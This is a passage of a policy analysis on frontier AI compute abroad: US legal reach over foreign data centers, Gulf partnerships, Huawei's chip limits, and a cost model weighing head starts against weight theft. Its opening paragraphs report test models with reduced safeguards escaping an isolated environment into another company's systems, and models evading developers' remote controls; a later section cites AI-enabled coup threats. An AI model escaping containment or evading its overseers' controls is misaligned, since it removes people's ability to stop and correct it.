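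A model in training might also get around the developer's software controls, leaving engineers unable to stop it remotely. If the data center were in Texas, the developer or the police could have the electricity cut off. In Abu Dhabi, they would have to ask the Emirati authorities, who would probably also want to stop a dangerous system but might disagree about whether it was dangerous, and a few hours of argument could matter.

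In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. US jurisdiction over OpenAI did not prevent the incident, so keeping runs in the United States does not remove the need for good containment. Keeping them there does make an investigation easier. After a similar failure in Abu Dhabi, US authorities could demand evidence from OpenAI, but they would need Emirati help to question Khazna's employees or examine machines that G42 owned.

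### What the study of 775 data centers found

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much foreign compute the United States could reach through American operators. In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 planned and working projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

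Against the American share of 48 percent by value, Chinese companies operated 5 percent, and only 1 percent outside China. To estimate total US legal reach, the researchers took a figure of 54 percent for the share of capacity inside the United States and added the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The United States could therefore have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's compute, or up to 80 percent for AI data centers. The researchers think this may be Washington's second most far-reaching tool for controlling AI abroad, after chip export controls.

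The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because the formula treats the 36 percent of the value with no identified operator as beyond American reach. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75 percent. It could be too high because China publishes little about its data centers, so the list probably leaves out many that no American company runs. With Epoch AI's newer figures, and assuming American companies operate nothing in China and 48 percent everywhere else, the result is 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.48), or about 81 percent.

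A newer count, *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) from CNAS, another Washington think tank, found a similar pattern. It tracks more than 170 national AI projects, many of which governments started in order to depend less on foreigners. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involve an American company.

The 76 percent figure describes legal claims, and the host country also has a claim to the same buildings. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would usually have to negotiate with the host before using its claim. Under their method, US reach in the Gulf depends heavily on operating contracts. Stargate UAE would count as within American reach because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Humain plans to run its own Nvidia clusters in Saudi Arabia, according to Chavez, so Washington would have no American operator to give orders to there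 and would rely mainly on its control over chip supplies.

### The case for building abroad

The best argument for American sites abroad is that they extend US influence to places that would otherwise have none. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the chips, the leading models and the cloud systems remain American or under American control even when another country hosts the building. A host that runs its banks, hospitals and ministries on this technology can't easily replace it, so the United States gains influence over the host's economy even though it gives up some control over the building.

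The Trump administration has made this a general policy. In April 2026, the Commerce Department opened applications for a program that helps American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), the program's rationale is that whoever builds the world's AI infrastructure will shape its standards and markets. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, a chipmaker whose chips G42 has sought to buy, made a similar argument for the UAE rule, telling Bloomberg that friendly countries should "remain within our technology ecosystem".

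US influence over compute abroad depends on enforceable terms. Chavez supports the Gulf partnerships but warns that, without good oversight, they could become American in name only. Mohammed Soliman, another supporter, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty". If he is right, American control over these sites may shrink as the hosts gain experience, much as critics fear.

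Refusing to place compute abroad also carries risks. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that countries facing strict US limits could quietly drift away from the US by building modest AI systems of their own and relying on open-weight models. That is plausible for everyday uses of AI but much less so for frontier training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year, and conclude that almost no other state can keep pace. If the US refused the UAE, the UAE would probably still have capable AI, but it would struggle to train a frontier model without American chips.

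### Could Huawei fill the gap?

At least for large training clusters, the evidence on production is against supporters' frequent claim that China will supply the chips if the United States doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reached similar figures even on assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei.

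Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese factories to make enough of it for Huawei to catch up by 2030. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis also expected memory to limit Huawei's output, although it thought the company could otherwise make millions of chips a year.

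If Huawei's best chip has half the performance of an H100, five would be needed to match one GB300. Replacing the UAE's reported annual quota would therefore take about 2.5 million Huawei chips, more than the two million that the Council on Foreign Relations assumed for the company's entire 2026 production. Huawei's chips are also in demand in China, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have already placed large orders and factories can barely keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

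China could still win smaller deals. In May 2025 Malaysia announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips, which Just Security describes as the first such deployment outside China. A few thousand chips can run Chinese models for a government or a telephone company, and users who get used to those models may keep using them. Beijing could also accept a chip shortage at home to win a prestigious customer.

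### The dangers of control by one country

The argument from share of compute assumes the world is better off if the United States holds most of the compute. Other countries have had reason to doubt this since the June 2026 directive cut them off from Anthropic's two best models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access and run models on their own soil where they can.

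Concentrating compute in the United States could be dangerous for Americans too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group, possibly including a head of state, could use advanced AI to seize power without many people's cooperation. Spreading compute across several countries might make that harder, because no single government could command all of it.

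Moving a cluster from Texas to Abu Dhabi is a strange way to guard against American dominance. It gives some control to a government with few checks on its rulers, and an American president could still give orders to the American operator. Sites in several democracies would spread control with less risk of handing it to unchecked rulers. Aschenbrenner's argument also allows for such sites, so people who fear American dominance and people who fear Gulf autocrats could agree on sites in Canada or Norway.

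## Would a developer place its single largest run abroad?

No leading American developer has publicly said that it trained a frontier model mainly outside the United States, and the largest clusters they are planning are in the country. A developer with enough capacity in Texas gains little by taking on the risks of a foreign host. That could change for a company that can't get enough power at home. OpenAI looks most likely to face that choice, around 2028.

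### Where the largest clusters are

According to Epoch AI, every site that has held the record for the most computing power since August 2024 is in the United States, in Nebraska, Tennessee, Indiana, Georgia or Ohio. The five sites that Epoch AI expects to be the largest by power when complete are also American: Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin (2,263 megawatts), New Carlisle (1,925), OpenAI's New Mexico campus (1,750), Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632) and xAI's Colossus 2 (1,531). Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are American, but it uses a lower size threshold for foreign ones, so it probably hasn't missed a site this large outside China.

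The table gives sizes in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI made these estimates around the middle of 2026, so those for later dates are projections.

| Developer | Large American sites it uses | Notable foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas: 1 million in November 2026 | Stargate UAE: 250,000 in December 2026, 2 million in January 2028 |
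| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana: 820,000 in June 2026, 1.7 million in March 2028 | Norway, under a reported deal for about 133 megawatts |
| Google | Goodnight, Texas: 250,000 in August 2026, 2 million in October 2027 | None in Epoch AI's data |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio: 1 million in October 2026; Hyperion, Louisiana: 3.7 million in January 2028 | None in Epoch AI's data |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta: 740,000 in June 2026; Fairwater Wisconsin: 890,000 in February 2027 | Sines, Portugal: 470,000 in September 2027 |
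| xAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee: 1.1 million in July 2026 | Saudi Arabia, planned with Humain: about 500 megawatts |

Developers share some of these sites. OpenAI and Microsoft both use the Fairwater sites, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, at both of xAI's Colossus clusters. So a developer short of chips can sometimes rent from a rival in Tennessee instead of going abroad.

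### What developers say their foreign sites are for

OpenAI's concrete promises about Stargate UAE concern inference. It said the partnership would make ChatGPT available across the UAE and bring its tools to government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation. Khaleej Times reported that in May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba likewise presented the campus as a way to reach users. But OpenAI also described the whole Stargate project as "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training. It has neither promised to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi nor ruled it out.

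Microsoft has been clearer about the UAE, where it intended to run inference at the sites G42 and Khazna were building. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of the Portuguese site, but that listing doesn't show what Microsoft will run there. xAI and Humain announced their Saudi data center in November 2025, along with a plan to offer xAI's Grok chatbot across the kingdom. Like OpenAI in the UAE, they made a specific promise to serve local users but didn't say how they would use the remaining chips.

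Anthropic's position is less clear. In his July 2025 memo, Dario Amodei opposed large training clusters in the Middle East while accepting Gulf money. Anthropic filed the prospectus (Form S-1) for a public share offering on October 26, 2026. According to EnterpriseAM, the prospectus mentions the Gulf only in a note about where the securities can be marketed. It therefore doesn't show whether Amodei's objection is still company policy.

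According to the filing, Anthropic wants more capacity outside the United States. Most of its data centers are in the United States, which exposes it to moratoriums, regulatory changes and power failures there, and it is expanding abroad to reduce that dependence, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. By April it had already begun hiring data center specialists for Europe and Australia, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. The Norwegian deal would fit that plan, but according to Forkast, Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters confirmed only that the agreement exists, not that Anthropic is the customer.

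Anthropic's spending still goes overwhelmingly to North America. It is developing about a dozen large data centers there for training and running its models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in newmoney's *Anthropic*. It also agreed to rent about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Anthropic announced that its own sites in Texas and New York would support "research and development at the frontier", but it has made no such statement about a foreign site.

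A developer can soon change how it uses a cluster, whatever the original description. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the data centers it tracks to experiment on, train and deploy models, and the same chips can often do all three. Many of the contracts also require payment whether or not the customer uses the chips. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion on such terms. A developer that has to pay for a cluster anyway will want to put its most valuable work there, even if it first rented the cluster for something else.

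### Has anyone already trained a frontier model abroad?

The training locations that developers have disclosed are in the United States. Google trained PaLM, its largest language model in 2022, in Oklahoma. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa, and xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis. Developers now say much less about where they train, so one of them could have done part of a recent run in another country without the public knowing.

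Google is the hardest case to check. In its technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it trained the largest one across several data centers, but it didn't say where they were. The sites had to stay synchronized, which is easier over short distances, and Google has groups of large sites close together around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. An American location is therefore likely, though not certain. Google DeepMind's London headquarters isn't evidence that Google trained any part of Gemini in Britain, because researchers there can manage a run in Nebraska.

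### When would a foreign site be worth the risk?

A simple model helps to show what a developer would be weighing. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a foreign site would be ready six months before the best American one, and each month is worth $1 billion to the developer. There is a 10 percent chance of an interruption abroad that delays the model by 12 months, and a theft of the weights would cost the developer $50 billion. Let q be the chance of theft that the foreign site adds. Then

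net gain = value of the head start − expected cost of interruption − expected cost of theft

= (6 × $1 billion) − (0.10 × 12 × $1 billion) − (q × $50 billion)

= $4.8 billion − (q × $50 billion)

The foreign site is worthwhile only if q is below 4.8 ÷ 50, or 9.6 percent. The table shows how that threshold varies when only one input changes.

| Input | Starting value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
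|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 6 months | 3.6% | 21.6% |
| Value of a month | $1 billion | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Loss from theft | $50 billion | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Chance of interruption | 10% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Length of interruption | 12 months | 10.8% | 7.2% |

The head start matters most. If it shrinks to 1.2 months, the expected delay from interruptions cancels it out, and the foreign site has no net benefit even with no added risk of theft. The head start also has to be measured against the best alternative site anywhere. If a site in Canada would be ready two months after the one in Abu Dhabi, then Abu Dhabi's head start is only two months, even if a site in Texas would take much longer.

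A billion dollars a month is at least a plausible order of magnitude for the value of finishing a new model sooner. CNA reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and Anthropic presumably expects to earn more than that from it. But the capacity also serves customers, so the price doesn't isolate the value of finishing sooner.

The loss from theft is the hardest number to choose, and probably the one on which a developer and the US government would disagree most. If each month of delay costs $1 billion, a $50 billion loss equals more than four years of delay. A developer might consider that too high if it expected only to lose its lead over Chinese companies, which IAPS put at seven to eight months. A loss of $8 billion would raise the threshold to 60 percent. The government would also count the harm if an adversary used the model for cyberattacks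 or weapons. If it put the total at $500 billion, the threshold would fall to about 1 percent. Training abroad could therefore be a sensible commercial decision for a developer but bad for the country. This is a better argument for some public control over the decision than the claim that developers are careless.

The chance of interruption matters less here because a 12-month delay is a far smaller loss than a theft, though it matters more if the developer has no spare cluster. Anthropic warned investors that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss or long outage of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. American sites can fail too, so the 10 percent should include only the extra risk of going abroad.

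### OpenAI's choice in 2028

At present, Stargate UAE would give OpenAI no head start. Epoch AI projects that it will have a quarter of Abilene's computing power at the end of 2026. A run that would occupy all of Abilene for 100 days would take about 400 days in Abu Dhabi, if OpenAI could use every chip equally well. OpenAI would finish about ten months later and take on the extra risks of training abroad.

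The comparison could look different in January 2028, when Stargate UAE would have twice the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Abilene in November 2026. OpenAI should have larger American options by then, in New Mexico and at Fairwater in Wisconsin, but both could fall short. In September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses delays outside a company's control, at the New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. Raimonde reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that environmental groups' opposition and regulatory setbacks had complicated Oracle's efforts to get power. At Fairwater, OpenAI has to share the chips with Microsoft.

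If the New Mexico site fell a year behind and Microsoft kept much of Fairwater for itself, Stargate UAE could be the largest single cluster available to OpenAI for part of 2028, provided it opened on time. Epoch AI based its projection on satellite images from before the war with Iran, and foreign projects are delayed too. By April 2026 OpenAI had put its Stargate projects in Britain and Norway on hold, according to The Decoder.

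### Local bans and the wait for power

On November 3, 2026, American voters supported restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to a Ballotpedia count in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Others only require approval, as in Grove City, Ohio, where a developer now needs it for a project that uses more than 20 megawatts.

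These results are a weaker reason to go abroad than they seem from the headline number. The contests took place in 38 local jurisdictions, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Reuters that developers could move a blocked project to another site, though this would take some time and money. In most cases the next site would probably be in another county or state. A developer can also try to win over the neighbors, as Anthropic did when it promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers.

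Texas matters more than any of the towns that voted. It could account for about a quarter of the American data center capacity expected to open by 2030, and Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated its Republican governor in November. She had promised to work toward repealing a law that gives large data centers 20 years of tax breaks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Losing the tax breaks would raise the cost of a site but wouldn't stop anyone from building it, so repeal would limit construction much less than a statewide moratorium would.

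If a national moratorium delayed American sites by two years, the foreign site's head start in the model would grow from six months to 30, and the foreign site would be the better choice at any added chance of theft below 57.6 percent. This creates a conflict for politicians who oppose both data centers at home and AI offshoring, because blocking data centers at home strengthens the case for training abroad. They could reconcile the two positions by exempting a few sites for frontier training or by steering developers toward allied countries.

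The shortage could also occur without a ban. Anthropic expects that training a single frontier model will soon take gigawatts of power, and that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts over the next several years. Anthropic made this forecast while arguing for faster construction, so it had a reason to estimate high. But if the power needed for a single run grows faster than the power available at a single site, even a country with plenty of electricity may have no site that can power the largest run.

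### Would cheaper power, chips or capital be enough?

Cheap electricity is a weak reason to move a run abroad, because getting power sooner is worth far more to the developer. A one-gigawatt cluster uses 2.4 million megawatt-hours in 100 days. If power in the Gulf cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, the developer would save $48 million. If delay costs $1 billion a month, a delay of about a day and a half would cancel that saving.

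Chips are a larger expense, so a host could influence the decision by subsidizing them. The 200,000 chips in the earlier example of an interrupted run cost $6 billion. If the host paid half, the $3 billion saving would be worth as much as a three-month head start. With no head start, the model's threshold would be (3 − 1.2) ÷ 50, or 3.6 percent. The subsidy would be a substantial incentive, but the developer would still have to believe that the foreign site added very little risk of theft.

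A developer can take foreign investment without building abroad. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and funds managed by the Australian bank Macquarie are to own a group of data centers built for Anthropic and provide most of the equity. Macquarie says the initial focus will be the United States. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi, so it could turn down an investor that insisted on a particular location. A developer with less money and large payments due might find that harder. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that payments for new data centers could fall due before the sites earn anything, newmoney reports.

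### Splitting the run between American sites

A developer can combine several sites instead of relying on one enormous one. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a dedicated network so that they can work on the same training job. Epoch AI projects that the two will together have about 1.63 million H100 equivalents by February 2027, more than six times what Stargate UAE was due to have by December 2026.

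Adding Stargate UAE's 250,000 to such a run would help only a little:

new length = 100 days × 1.63 ÷ (1.63 + 0.25) = 87 days

The developer would save 13 days, worth about $440 million in the model, only if the distant chips worked as efficiently as the others. With a theft still costing $50 billion, the extra site would pay only if it raised the chance of theft by less than 0.9 percentage points. Multi-site training therefore weakens the case for a foreign site when that site is small compared with the sites at home. If most of the new capacity were abroad, multi-site training would make that capacity easier to include.

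Linking sites also makes local bans a somewhat less pressing problem, because four 500-megawatt sites in different states may be easier to get approved than one two-gigawatt site. But the developer has to duplicate equipment, handle more complicated engineering, and give up the complete isolation that the SL5 draft recommends for the most sensitive weights.

### How reinforcement learning blurs the question

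In pre-training, chips at different sites have to exchange information about every adjustment to the weights. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work consists of the model attempting tasks, and the attempts don't depend on each other. A developer could divide the work like this:

1. A central site sends the current weights to several other sites.
2. Each of those sites runs the model on different tasks, such as fixing a piece of software, and records its attempts.
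3. A program scores the attempts.
4. The central site collects the attempts and scores and uses them to adjust the weights.
5. It sends out the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

The sites can usually keep working with slightly outdated weights while they wait for new ones, so they don't need an especially fast connection. Sending a one-terabyte model once an hour takes about 2.2 gigabits a second. The pre-training run split between Abu Dhabi and Fujairah in the earlier example needed 8 terabits a second, about 3,600 times as much. If a site produced 10 million word fragments a second at four bytes each, sending its attempts back would take about 0.3 gigabits a second.

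In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, generating the attempts on machines scattered around the world. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, and Prime Intellect published the weights, so it did not need to keep them secret on other people's machines. The experiment shows that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but not that a developer could use it safely for an unreleased frontier model.

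The big developers already have some of the software they would need. Anthropic has built a system that distributes work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Developers also have a financial reason to use foreign sites this way, because an inference site in Abu Dhabi has idle chips when its users are asleep, and these could generate training attempts at little extra cost. Frontier training may therefore reach the Gulf gradually, through spare hours at inference sites, without any announcement that a run has moved there.

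Interruption would matter less in such an arrangement, because losing one of the outlying sites would only slow the run. But theft would matter more, because every site that generates attempts needs a copy of the unreleased model's current weights. If each of six sites independently had a 3 percent chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 percent. The outlying sites don't need the optimizer state, so a thief there would get a working model but not everything needed to resume training exactly where the developer left off.

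It also becomes hard to say where the run took place. Suppose half of a model's training compute goes to pre-training in Texas and half to reinforcement learning. If four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute goes to attempts, and half of those happen in Abu Dhabi, a fifth of the run's compute is used abroad. The developer could still truthfully say that it adjusted the weights only in Texas.

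A rule about training locations would have to settle cases like this. The AI diffusion rule barred training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the top tier of countries but exempted inference, and generating attempts is arguably both training and inference. Moolenaar's demand that all frontier training take place in the United States has the same ambiguity. Brookings avoids it by grouping inference for research with training when it describes the facilities where the security risks are greatest. A rule could similarly cover every site that holds the weights of an unreleased frontier model, regardless of what the chips there are used for.
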